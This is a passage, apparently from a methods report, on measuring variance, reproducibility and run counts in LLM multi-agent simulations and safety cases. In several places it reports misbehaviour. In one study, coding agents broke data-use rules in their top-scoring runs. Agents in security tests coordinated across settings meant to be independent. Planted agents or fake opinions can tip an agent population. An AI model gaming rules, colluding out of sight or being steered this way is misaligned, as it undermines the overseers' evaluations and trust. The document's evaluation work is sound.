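| AI agents, cheating networks | Neighbours' last submissions | No, replaced each round | Varies by problem | Unknown | 12 networks, several set-ups | Cheating spread on one problem only |
| AI agents, free conversation | Messages, posts and own memories | Yes, in memory | Not measured | Unknown | 10 | Most early contacts ended |

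### What separates runs that diverge from runs that agree

People could see which side was ahead on both the party statements and the two-option questions. Early leads lasted mainly on the party statements, where people's response to a lead was large compared with the difference in appeal between the two sides.

In the song experiments, people judged each song for themselves once they had tried it. But a high count seems to have swayed the AI agents' judgement of a song as well as their choice of which to try, so a weak song could keep its lead.

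If choices accumulate, a lead becomes harder to reverse over time. If agents revise their choices, an unfavoured majority lasts only until random changes break it up. This took about 400 rounds on average in the earlier example of 50 agents, so that majority would usually still be in place at the end of a 100-round test, but almost never at the end of a 10,000-round test.

How closely runs agree also depends on what an evaluator measures. The Music Lab worlds moved towards the same order of songs, but the size of each hit still varied between worlds. In the work of Alisch and colleagues, the shape of the network was more consistent across runs than who was paired with whom.

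### Defining the early share

The early share at time *t* is the fraction of the variance between replicate runs that their first *t* steps account for. (It is a different quantity from an option's share of the early choices.) Let *Y* be the final outcome, such as the percentage of agents that choose "Neon Garden", and let *H*ₜ be everything that has happened in a run up to *t*. Each history has an expected final outcome, E[*Y* | *H*ₜ], which is the average over all the ways the run could continue from there. The early share is

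Var(E[*Y* | *H*ₜ]) / Var(*Y*).

This is a fraction between 0 and 1 because of the law of total variance. We can write a run's outcome as the expected outcome for its history plus a remainder that depends on what happens after *t*. For every history, the remainder averages zero over the possible continuations, so it is uncorrelated with the expected outcome and the two variances add up:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *H*ₜ]) + E[Var(*Y* | *H*ₜ)].

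The first term is the variance between histories, and the second is the average variance still to come. The early share is 0 at the start, when all replicate runs have the same history, and 1 at the end. It never decreases as the run goes on, because a longer history contains everything in the shorter one. In a long run of the Pólya urn, the early share is *n*/(*n* + *s*), as worked out earlier.

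In the two-song example where agents follow the leader, "Neon Garden" ends up ahead in 63/95 of runs. This rises to 87/95 if the first agent picks "Neon Garden" and falls to 27/95 if the first agent picks "Broken Clock". The first agent picks "Neon Garden" 60% of the time and "Broken Clock" 40% of the time, so the variance between these two probabilities is 0.6 × 0.4 × (60/95)², or about 0.096. The variance of the result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, is (63/95) × (32/95), or about 0.223. The first agent's pick therefore accounts for 43% of the variance in the result of a long run.

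Early steps can account for a similar fraction of the variance in a system that corrects itself. If agents copy one random earlier pick half the time, the first ten agents account for about 40% of the variance in a run of 1,000. But the standard deviation of the final share is only 4 percentage points, compared with 24 in the follow-the-leader version. The fraction due to early steps therefore means little unless the total variance is reported with it.

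### Estimating the early share by branching

An evaluator can estimate how much the early steps decided by stopping several runs after step *t*, saving each run's complete state, and continuing from each state several times with fresh randomness. If continuations from the same state end close together while those from different states end differently, the first *t* steps decided most of the outcome.

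Suppose an evaluator saves ten histories and continues each five times. The average outcomes of the ten histories have a variance of 0.042, and the variance among continuations of the same history averages 0.010. The 0.042 overstates the variance between histories because each average comes from only five continuations, which adds 0.010/5 = 0.002 of noise. Subtracting this leaves 0.040. The total variance is 0.040 + 0.010 = 0.050, so the early share is 0.040/0.050, or 80%.

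The correction is small here, but it matters when the early steps decide little. If they decided nothing, the averages of five continuations would still differ by chance, and the uncorrected calculation would put the early steps' share at 17%. With two continuations per history, it would be 33%. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses the same correction to separate the effect of AI-written reward functions from the effect of random training seeds. It sets negative estimates to zero, which is reasonable for one estimate but makes an average over many too high. Another analysis in the paper puts a single component at up to 440% of the total variance, which shows how unstable such estimates can be.

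The 80% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 94% if outcomes roughly follow a bell curve. Many more continuations of the same ten histories would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only ten histories. Runs with two end states don't follow a bell curve, and ten histories may miss the rarer ending.

The procedure is worth repeating at step zero, where the early share should be 0. A high value means the runs already differed before any agent acted. This check can distinguish a Pólya urn from the equivalent series of coin tosses, because continuations from the same starting state end close together only in the coin version.

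The saved state has to include everything that affects later choices, and the current split of opinions may not be enough. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) forecast group opinion after three observed rounds and found that adding past opinions improved the forecast for one of two models. Rerunning from the beginning is not a safe substitute for saving the state, even at temperature 0.

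Some simulation tools already support branching. *WhatIf* (2026) describes one that saves agents' histories, decisions and group messages each round and can start a new run from any saved round. In *SocioVerse2* (2026), a branch inherits the recorded history of its parent run, and each agent resumes with the same memory. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) notes that branching saves money because the early turns are generated only once. If *t* is halfway through a run, ten histories with five continuations each cost as much as 30 full runs instead of 50. That paper's snapshots store the original random seed, which an evaluator would have to change to measure the early share, because otherwise the five continuations could all be the same.

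### Other measures of early influence

The correlation between early and late popularity is the weakest measure of how much the early steps decided, because it doesn't separate a song's intrinsic appeal from chance. Hashemi and colleagues pooled all 48 songs and eight worlds to calculate it, so it could be high even if all eight worlds were identical.

Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, analysed more than 1.5 million interactions in teams of AI agents and found that claims which attracted early engagement went on to attract more. They describe this as consistent with reinforcement, but better claims would also tend to attract more engagement both early and late, so the early engagement may not have caused the later engagement.

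Comparing each song only with itself across worlds removes the effect of appeal. An evaluator could correlate a song's early share of recommendations in each world with its final share in the same world. With enough worlds, the square of this correlation gives a minimum for the fraction of the variation in final share that was decided by that early point, since a straight-line prediction from one number cannot be better than the best prediction from the whole history up to then. Eight worlds are too few for one song, because even two unrelated sets of eight numbers have an average squared correlation of 1/7, or about 14%.

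Unpredictability, *U*, also compares each song with itself across worlds, so differences in appeal between songs do not count as chance. Comparing *U* with the independent baseline shows whether letting agents see the counts made the worlds diverge, but not when the outcome was settled. Two systems could have the same *U* even if the tenth agent settled the outcome in one and the five-hundredth in the other.

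Planted leads give the clearest evidence of cause, because the researcher creates the lead and assigns it to an option at random. But a group might keep a planted 95% majority indefinitely and still have a low early share, because ordinary runs never produce a majority that large.

Of these measures, only branching directly estimates how much of the outcome was settled by a given time *t*. If all runs start from the same state, it also shows that events before *t* caused the differences between histories. It does not show which choice was responsible.

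Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, looks for that choice by redrawing one step at a time and letting the agent continue. Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, so a harmless step can appear important if it comes before the decisive one. Shah therefore picks the latest step where a redraw still detectably changes the outcome. The method found the right step in artificial cases with a known cause. However, the step it picks may depend on the number of replays, since more replays can detect smaller effects at later steps.

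*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) distinguishes a step's direct effect from its total effect, which includes its influence on later steps. The total effect is the relevant one for early anchors, because a step with almost no direct effect can still have a large total effect by changing what an agent does next.

### What replay experiments have found

Several studies in 2026 restarted AI agents from intermediate states, often to find faults. For *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems working on web tasks. When they reran the tasks from the beginning, the same failure recurred 68% of the time. When they restored the recorded history up to the step where the failure occurred and let the agents continue, it recurred 81% of the time. The difference grew with the length of the restored history, from 10 percentage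 points for two or three steps to 18 for four to eight and 26 for nine or more.

This is good evidence that a run's history affects how it fails, but it does not show how much of the outcome the early steps decided. Failures also recurred often from a fresh start, which suggests that the task itself explained many of them. The researchers also selected runs that had failed and restarted each one just before its failure. The short and long histories came from different runs, so length may not be the only reason the difference grew.

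Shimao and Khern-am-nuai branched a 20-round discussion of health financing by a committee of five agents. They slightly altered the model's internal state at points where its top two candidates for the next token were almost tied, which changed the text that followed. The committee then continued without random sampling. All 16 unaltered continuations reproduced the original exactly. Of the 15 that branched at a near-tie, four changed a preference or decision at some point, and three ended in a different final decision. A tiny alteration can therefore change a committee's decision, but the three in 15 should not be read as a rate, because the researchers chose which branches to follow.

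*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring the early share for single agents. The researchers recorded 499 attempts to find the files relevant to a software issue, and resumed them several times from selected points to estimate the expected outcome at each point. Most of the variation was between tasks, and the effects of individual steps were too weak to locate with a practical number of replays. The variation between tasks is also a reason to use the same task for every history when estimating an early share, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a high share before any agent had acted.

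Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, edited conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's later messages. In 64% of 237 conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements changed nothing. Some of these improvements probably happened by chance, because they tested about six replies per conversation. Editing still helped on average when compared with unedited replays, but that comparison covered only one of the five models.

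Other studies replayed groups of agents. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) describes 30 games in which agents try to identify hidden opponents. The researchers saved each game at the start of every day and replayed days with and without changes to one player's language. They ran the unchanged version twice to measure ordinary variation. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) continues a single recorded history with one part of the system's rules intact, broken or restored. Rerunning from the beginning would also have changed the agents' earlier reports, which could have affected the outcome.

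Alisch and colleagues restarted their social world with two agents' memories and conversation histories swapped. From its next turn, each agent behaved like the one whose memories it had received. This shows how strongly saved history can affect an agent, but not how much the early hours of a run determined what the population did later.

None of these studies reports an early share for a population of AI agents, because none splits the variance of the population's final outcome into the part between histories and the part among continuations of the same history.

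### Why no single percentage holds for agent communities

The early share depends on the system and on when it is measured. In the Pólya urn, the first ten draws determine far less of the outcome if the urn starts with more balls. In the example of 50 agents that revise their opinions, the early rounds could determine most of the outcome of a 100-round test but almost none of the outcome after 10,000 rounds. With larger groups, the outcome can be the same in every run, which leaves no variance to divide between early and later steps.

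Whether interaction amplifies or reduces the effect of a small difference also depends on the model. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a repeated game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. They reworded the agents' personas while keeping the intended strategy the same. With GPT-5.2, this changed the cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points against opponents that followed fixed rules, and by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Interaction also amplified the effect for Claude and Gemini models but reduced it by 9 points for a DeepSeek model. These experiments changed the set-up rather than repeating identical runs, so the numbers are not early shares. Still, because the effect of interaction varies by model, a percentage measured with one model may not hold for another.

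Even the outcomes that agree may change with the configuration. Alisch and colleagues found that the same pairs re-formed more often than the agents' sociability would predict, but only in their original set-up and not with the other models and sets of personas they tried. An estimate of the early share therefore applies to a particular outcome, time, run length and configuration. For example, the estimate might be 80% for the final share of "Neon Garden" after 50 choices in runs of 1,000 agents with one model and prompt.

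## What counts as a reproduction, and how many runs it takes

"Neon Garden" wins the follow-the-leader song contest about two times in three, so two laboratories that each run the contest once will report different winners about 45% of the time. Whether the second result counts against the first depends on what the first laboratory claimed. A different winner contradicts the claim that "Neon Garden" always wins but supports the claim that either song can win, which a single run cannot show.

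### Repeating a transcript, a distribution or an effect

An exact replay of a run confirms only that the laboratory kept a complete record. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, propose a more useful standard for research with language models. A replication succeeds if it recovers the same distribution of results, even if the individual outputs differ. A replication of the song contest would therefore need to produce the same two end states in similar proportions.

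Showing that two proportions are similar takes many runs. Suppose "Neon Garden" wins six runs out of eight in one laboratory and three out of eight in the other. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 31% of the time, so a standard test finds no significant difference. But the true rates could still be far apart. The laboratories should agree in advance on how large a difference would matter. If they choose 10 percentage points, and their song contests are in fact identical, each laboratory needs about 380 runs to have an 80% chance of showing that the win rates are within that margin.

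Researchers can also reproduce the size of a causal effect without reproducing its direction. Zheng and colleagues had eight copies of one model discuss a budget for 30 rounds, and gave them a short personality questionnaire before and after. In control runs, the agents had the same background documents but no discussion. Summed over five traits, the answers shifted 0.92 points more with discussion than without it when the budget was for community grants, and 0.91 points more when it was for retraining workers. But the largest changes were increases in extraversion and neuroticism in the first case, and decreases in agreeableness and openness in the second.

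The choice of control also affects what a reproduction shows. Agents that reasoned alone for the same number of model calls shifted too, by more than three quarters as much as agents that talked to each other. The remaining difference could be due to chance. A laboratory that reproduces the shift after 30 rounds of discussion may therefore not have reproduced an effect of hearing from other agents.

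Fields define "reproducibility" and "replicability" differently, sometimes in opposite ways. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions, under which reproducibility means that another team gets the result with the original materials, and replicability means that another team gets it with its own materials. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use "replicability" when the model and data are the same, and "reproducibility" when the model is the same but the data are new. Stating what stayed the same and what changed is clearer than relying on either term.

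### What a report has to disclose

*ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reviewed 28 published simulations with language-model agents and asked whether someone else could rebuild each one from the paper and its linked files. No paper fully specified its main call to the model. In 37% of cases, a reader couldn't tell how many runs the researchers had done, and 93% of papers didn't report how often the software failed to get a usable answer from the model. One person did all the scoring, so these percentages are rough.

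Downes and colleagues also rebuilt the naming game of Ashery and colleagues with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran eight versions of it 20 times each. In the baseline version, seven of the 20 runs ended on M. Under the original instructions, the model predicts a player's choice as an outside observer. When they addressed the model as the player instead, all 20 runs ended on M and got there three times faster. A laboratory that overlooked this difference in the instructions could easily think it had failed to replicate the baseline result.

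The other six versions changed details such as the order in which agents saw their past games. Depending on the version, 30% to 55% of runs ended on M, but 20 runs per version are too few to distinguish these rates from the baseline. Reliably telling 35% from 55% would take about 96 runs per version.

A report on a multi-agent system should therefore give at least:

- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the runs;
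- every prompt word for word, including how the software displays counts or earlier messages;
- the sampling settings, and what the software does with answers it cannot read;
- the order in which agents act, and what each of them can see;
- what the random seed controls;
- how many runs the researchers started, finished and discarded, and why they stopped when they did;
- the final outcome of every run, alongside the independent baseline.

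Even a model's name can be ambiguous. In one of the comparisons by Zheng and colleagues, the provider labeled the model "deepseek-chat" in the runs with discussion and "deepseek-v4-flash" in the runs without it, so any difference between those runs could be partly due to the model.

A report needs to explain what its seeds control, because they can control much more than text sampling. In the discussion experiments of Fadel and colleagues, a seed also fixed the agents' dispositions, their starting opinions and the order they acted in. Groups with the same seed shared a population, so the researchers do not count them as independent replications.

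### Five hundred tasks that do not affect each other

Variation between runs is much easier to handle when there is no feedback between agents. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 configurations of a single coding agent, combining three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings. Each configuration attempted the same 500 software issues ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of issues solved. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation across runs was 1.0 to 1.8 points.

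Individual runs could diverge sharply. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next step slightly differently. In one run it then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the issue.

But what happens on one issue doesn't affect the next, so good and bad luck mostly cancel out over 500 issues. If the issues are independent, the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so using 2,000 similar issues would cut it from 1.5 points to about 0.75. In the follow-the-leader song contest, by contrast, the standard deviation is 24 points with 1,000 agents and would be about the same with a million.

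Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs it takes to compare two agents. If each agent's score has standard deviation σ, the difference between two averages of *R* runs has a standard error of σ√(2/*R*). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, Δ must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. This gives

*R* = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/Δ)².

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs about nine runs to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. With the song contest's standard deviation of 24 points, detecting a 10-point change in the average share would take about 90 runs per version.

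### What 5,760 choices are worth

The effective sample size is the number of independent choices that would estimate the average share as precisely as the actual runs do. It depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the fraction of the variation in agents' choices that comes from differences between runs. ρ is also the average correlation between two choices in the same run.

Let *p* be an option's average share over many runs. Counting 1 if an agent picks the option and 0 if not, a single choice has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and two choices from the same run have an average covariance of ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The total for a run of *n* agents has *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances. Dividing their sum by *n*² gives the variance of the run's share:

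*p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*.

Averaging *R* separate runs divides this by *R*. The average of *N* independent choices would have variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, and setting the two equal gives

*N* = *Rn*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

For each model, the ranked-song experiment had eight worlds of 720 agents, or 5,760 agents in all. With a ρ of 0.1, their choices give as much information about an average share as 79 independent choices would. For an option with an average share of one half, a ρ of 0.1 means that the share in a single run has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Doubling the number of runs would raise the effective sample size to 158, while doubling the number of agents in each run would raise it only to 79.5.

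If ρ stays the same, adding agents can't raise the effective sample size above *R*/ρ. In the Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each colour, the final share has variance 1/12 and a single draw has variance 1/4, so ρ is 1/3. Eight runs of this urn therefore have an effective sample size of at most 24 independent draws.

In a system that corrects itself, ρ falls as runs get longer. Under the two-song rule in which agents copy one random earlier pick half the time, a run of 1,000 agents is equivalent to about 134 independent choices, and a run of 10,000 to about 1,020. Under the follow-the-leader rule, a run of either length is equivalent to about four. An evaluator should therefore measure ρ at the run length of interest, because a value from short runs may not hold in long ones.

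Estimates of ρ from a few runs are also unreliable. Zheng and colleagues got values from −0.079 to 0.129 for their questionnaire results. The highest came from five runs in which the agents had no contact, so feedback cannot explain it. If that estimate were accurate, the 40 agents across those runs would provide only as much information as 21 independent agents. A low estimate from so few runs does not justify treating agents as independent. It is safer to reduce each run to one number, such as the final share, and base the statistics on those numbers.

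### The number of runs depends on the question

| Question | Assumptions | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| What is the average share, to within 5 percentage points? | All final shares equally likely, 95% confidence | 129 |
| What is the standard deviation between runs, to within about 10%? | Bell-curve outcomes, one standard error | 51 |
| Does the system have another end state? | It occurs in 10% of runs, 95% chance of seeing it | 29 |
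| Is an outcome that never occurred rarer than 1%? | 95% confidence | 299 |
| Do two systems fail at different rates? | True rates of 10% and 30%, 80% chance of detecting the difference | 62 per system |

The first number comes from the margin of error of an average, 1.96σ/√*R*. If every final share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, σ is 1/√12, or about 0.289. Setting the margin to 0.05 gives *R* = (1.96 × 0.289/0.05)², which rounds up to 129. The follow-the-leader contest would need about 86 runs. The self-correcting contest with 1,000 agents would need only about three, if the evaluator already knew how little its runs varied.

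A standard deviation estimated from *R* runs has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2(*R* − 1)) when outcomes follow a bell curve. At 51 runs this is 10%, which means the estimate has about a two-in-three chance of being within 10% of the true value. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 193 runs. A rare second end state makes the estimate less precise. If one run in ten ends far from the rest, and there is little other variation, it takes about 178 runs to get the standard error down to 10%, because the estimate depends heavily on how many of the unusual runs turn up.

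If an outcome occurs with probability *q* in each run, the chance that *R* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*R*. With *q* = 0.1, this chance first falls below 5% at 29 runs. With eight runs, the number of worlds in each condition of the song experiments, it is 43%.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the probability of an outcome that has never occurred. If that probability were 1% or more, the chance of 299 runs all missing the outcome would be less than 5%, so 299 runs without it give a 95% upper limit of 1%. After *R* runs without the outcome, the limit is approximately 3/*R*. This approximation is too high when *R* is small. After eight runs, it gives 37.5%, while the exact limit is 31%. These limits apply to independent runs, so observing 299 agents in a single run without the outcome does not give a limit of 1%.

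To compare two failure rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula is

*R* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]²/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The first term sets how large an observed difference must be to count as significant, and the second allows for the chance that a real difference looks smaller than it is. With rates of 10% and 30%, *R* is 62. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious when there are few failures, needs about 72 runs per system.

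An evaluator cannot get around these numbers by comparing runs in pairs. Eight runs form 28 pairs, but the seven signed differences between run 1 and the other runs determine the remaining 21. For bell-curve outcomes, the average difference over the 28 pairs has a standard error of 27%, compared with 14% if the pairs were independent, so they give about as precise an estimate as eight independent pairs. Hashemi and colleagues had a similar problem when they pooled 48 songs over eight worlds to calculate correlations. They note that the 384 combinations are not independent replicates, and report no significance tests for them.

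### Recent advice on run counts

A small experiment may have too few runs to produce a significant result, however large the difference between groups. Zheng and colleagues use a permutation test, which divides the runs into two groups in every possible way and counts how many divisions produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Six runs can form two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every run in one group scores higher than every run in the other, the reverse division is equally extreme, so the *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs in each group, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

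In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested single agents on one long task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent program and model 52 times each. Results varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six combinations. When they compared two agent programs using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

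The best of three attempts, excluding any that broke the rules on using data, was still usually a better program than a single attempt produced. Ten of the 312 runs broke those rules, including the seven with the highest scores. At that rate, a three-run test would include a rule-breaking run only about 9% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore recommend reporting rule-breaking alongside quality.

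Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, repeated questions up to 64 times to see how consistently agents answered them. They recommend 8 to 16 attempts per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. They also use an intraclass correlation, but they group attempts by question, so a high value means an agent tends to get the same result each time it attempts a question, which makes its results more reliable. When the groups are runs of a multi-agent system, a high value means each run provides less information.

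For simulated societies, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* criticises studies that rely on a single run and uses 30 runs with different seeds. By the formulas above, 30 runs have a 96% chance of including an end state that occurs in 10% of runs. But if an end state never occurs in the 30 runs, its probability could still be as high as 9.5%.

### A working procedure

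A sensible evaluation starts with a pilot of about ten runs, to find faults and get a first estimate of the variation between runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a pilot of only two or three runs for coding benchmarks, but each of those runs covers 99 problems. A run of an interacting population provides only one final outcome. Even with ten runs, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 24%. The number of runs needed for a given margin of error is proportional to the square of this estimate, so the calculated number could easily be off by half.

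The next step is to measure the independent baseline. Splitting one large independent world into random halves, as in the song experiments, shows how much two groups differ by chance. Several independent runs, spread over the same days as the runs with feedback, would also show changes in the model or server, which random halves can't show because both contain agents from the same periods.

Then the evaluator should plot an option's share against the number of choices so far, with a separate line for each run. Lines that settle into two groups suggest two end states, while lines that are still converging suggest slow self-correction. A plot of the average would hide both patterns. Hashemi and colleagues plotted divergence from the independent baseline this way, with a separate line for each of the eight worlds.

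Starting runs from deliberately chosen states can reveal an end state that ordinary runs rarely reach. The evaluator might start ten runs with a large lead for one option and ten with an equally large lead for the other. If all 20 converge on the same share, those starts can probably reach only one end state. If the two groups still differ at the end, the system may have two end states, or the runs may be too short. The evaluator can't use these runs to estimate how often each end state occurs, because the evaluator chose where they began.

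Before the main runs begin, the evaluator should write down the outcome to measure, the number of runs and the rule for stopping. An evaluator who checks the results at five equally spaced points, and stops as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level, has about a 14% chance of finding a difference between identical systems.

The same problem affects limits on rare outcomes. Suppose an evaluator plans 299 runs to show that a failure is rarer than 1%, but one run fails. A plan that allowed one failure from the start would have needed 473 runs, so the evaluator might add 174 runs to reach 473, see no further failures and claim the 1% limit. An evaluator who does this would wrongly pass a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% about 7.6% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

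### Cost, and long runs against short ones

Each agent in the song experiment needed two prompts, so a world of 720 agents took at least 1,440 model calls. Running 299 such worlds with one model would take about 430,000 calls, more than the main experiment used for all 13 models. The price of a run also depends on the software around the model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that one agent program cost $0.08 per run and another cost $1.86 with the same model, mostly because the programs differed in how much repeated text the provider could reuse from a cache. At those prices, 299 runs would cost about $24 or $556.

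When the total number of attempts at benchmark questions is fixed, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend using more questions with fewer attempts at each. The equivalent for multi-agent systems is to use more runs with fewer agents in each. With 5,760 agents in total and a ρ of 0.1 in both cases, 40 runs of 144 agents are equivalent to about 376 independent choices, while eight runs of 720 agents are equivalent to about 79.

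Starting a run also has a cost. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of attempts per problem from the cost of a new problem and the cost of each attempt. The same reasoning gives the best number of agents per run:

*n* = √[(cost of starting a run/cost of one agent) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If starting a run costs as much as 100 agents and ρ is 0.1, the best length is 30 agents.

This formula only addresses how to estimate the average share efficiently. It ignores the possibility that a run of 30 agents may behave differently from one of 720. Short runs can exaggerate divergence that would later correct itself and can miss rare events that need time to happen. A reasonable compromise is to do many short runs, save their final states and continue a random selection of them for much longer. Choosing only the most interesting ones would distort the results. If the long runs keep the order and spread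 they had at the end of the short stage, the short runs are probably long enough.

The evaluator also has to divide the available runs between repeating the same tasks and trying different ones. Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 programming problems and found that, for the typical model, even unlimited repetition would narrow the margin of error for new problems by only about 14%. The remaining uncertainty came from having only 99 problems. Running a system 1,000 times with the same 48 songs would show precisely what happens with those songs, but not how much the result depends on the list. Ten runs on each of ten lists would reveal more about how a population handles song lists in general than 100 runs on one list.

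## What repeated runs can support in a safety claim

Evaluators test a multi-agent system to learn about future runs. In aviation and nuclear power, developers often present this reasoning as a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives a system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope in which the case holds. Repeated runs provide evidence, but in a system with feedback that evidence can have a narrow scope.

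### From test runs to deployments

Suppose a company runs a team of coding agents 60 times, and the team never takes a shortcut that exposes customer data. The zero-event formula gives a 95% upper limit of 4.9% on the probability of this harm per run. If the true probability is 4.9% and the company deploys 20 independent copies of the team, the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.951²⁰, or about 63%.

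This is a pessimistic reading of the tests, not a forecast. If the true probability of harm were 0.1% per run, the 20 deployments would have only a 2% chance of any harm, and 60 test runs would usually still show none. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any harm across all 20 deployments is below 5%, the company would need 1,169 test runs without harm, or about 58 for each deployment.

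The calculation treats each deployment as one more run of the tested system, which is true only if the agents, tools, population size, starting conditions and duration are all the same.

The agents may change because a developer updates the model. In the majority-of-three market, making customers slightly more conformist turned one end state into two, so even a small update could make the 60 runs a poor guide. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) add in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that the links between agents may change during deployment, and that agents adapt to each other and to their shared environment.

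A new tool can introduce feedback that the tests did not have. If agents had separate folders during testing but share one in deployment, later agents can read an early mistake and build on it.

Adding agents can also make a team perform worse. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. Larger groups merged a smaller fraction of their proposed code changes into the shared program, and the drop was steep for two older models. A test with 10 agents would have overestimated how well a team of 80 performs.

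Longer deployments are more likely to cause harm even if the risk per round stays constant. If each of the 60 test runs lasted 100 rounds, they would cover 6,000 rounds in total, which puts the upper limit on the risk at about 0.05% per round. At that limit, a deployment of 10,000 rounds would have a 99% chance of harm. The real risk could be far lower, but these tests cannot establish that. Feedback may also change the risk over time, in which case a constant rate estimated from short runs would not apply to long ones. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI found its model remembered instructions less reliably in long runs, and that the company considers tests more useful when they match the environments and timeframes of real use.

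### Starts that no test covered

Test runs often begin with an empty history, while a deployed team may inherit code, messages and a majority opinion. Someone may have chosen that starting state.

Take the earlier example of agents that revise their opinions, with conformity β = 1.5 and bias *h* = 0.05. A group of 500 that starts evenly split ends on its less favoured side about once in 100 runs. Sixty such runs would miss this ending 55% of the time. Now suppose someone adds agents that always support the less favoured opinion, *z* of them for every ordinary agent. If *M* is the balance of opinion in the whole group, De Marzo and colleagues' equation for the points where the group stops drifting becomes

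*M* = (tanh[β(*M* + *h*)] − *z*)/(1 + *z*).

As *z* rises, the end state on the favoured side moves towards the tipping point, and the two merge and vanish at a *z* of about 0.14, or 70 added agents in a group of 500. Given enough time, almost every run then moves to the less favoured side. If the 70 agents leave, the group will typically stay on that side for longer than any test could last.

De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always chose "biological sex classification" to a group of 50 Gemma agents, and the group kept that opinion after the 35 were removed. But even 225 added agents could not permanently move a group away from "renewable energy". For some opinion pairs, adding fewer than one agent for every ten was enough to tip the group. Because each agent responds to the opinions it sees, an attacker might get the same effect with fake opinions, or with a small minority of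 agents that posts very often.

Random replicates would still correctly estimate the ordinary risk in this example, at about 1%. They give no upper bound on the risk from an attacker, because an attacker does not choose starting states at random.

### When deployments influence one another

The 63% figure assumes that the 20 deployments have no effect on each other. Suppose instead that they share a library of past solutions, and that once any deployment fails, there is a 50% chance that all the others copy the failure. The chance of at least one failure is still 63%, but the expected number of failures rises from about one to nearly seven.

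As in the cheating example, a shared trigger concentrates the harm. If an event with a 4.9% chance of occurring makes all 20 deployments fail, and none fail without it, the expected number of failures is still about one. The chance of any failure falls to 4.9%, but if the event occurs, no working deployment is left to take over.

Contact can also reduce harm, for example if one team warns the others about a bad shortcut. Either way, the 4.9% limit no longer applies. The 20 connected deployments form one larger system, and none of the 60 tests of separate teams ran that system or exposed a team to another team's successes or failures.

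Keeping runs separate is not always easy. Anderson reports that during security tests in 2026, agents coordinated with other agents in settings that were meant to be independent. If agents in the 60 test runs can contact agents in other runs, the runs may provide much less evidence than 60 independent ones.

### Claims about agents, averages and end states

People often merge three claims when they say that a multi-agent system is safe.

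| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Each agent behaves well alone | Many trials of single agents, including tasks that another agent has already taken in a bad direction |
| The population behaves well on average | Replicate runs of the whole system, with a harm score for each run and a margin of error based on the number of runs |
| Harmful end states are rare or unreachable | For "rare", enough runs from realistic starts to give an acceptable upper limit; for "unreachable", a barrier that works whatever the agents choose |

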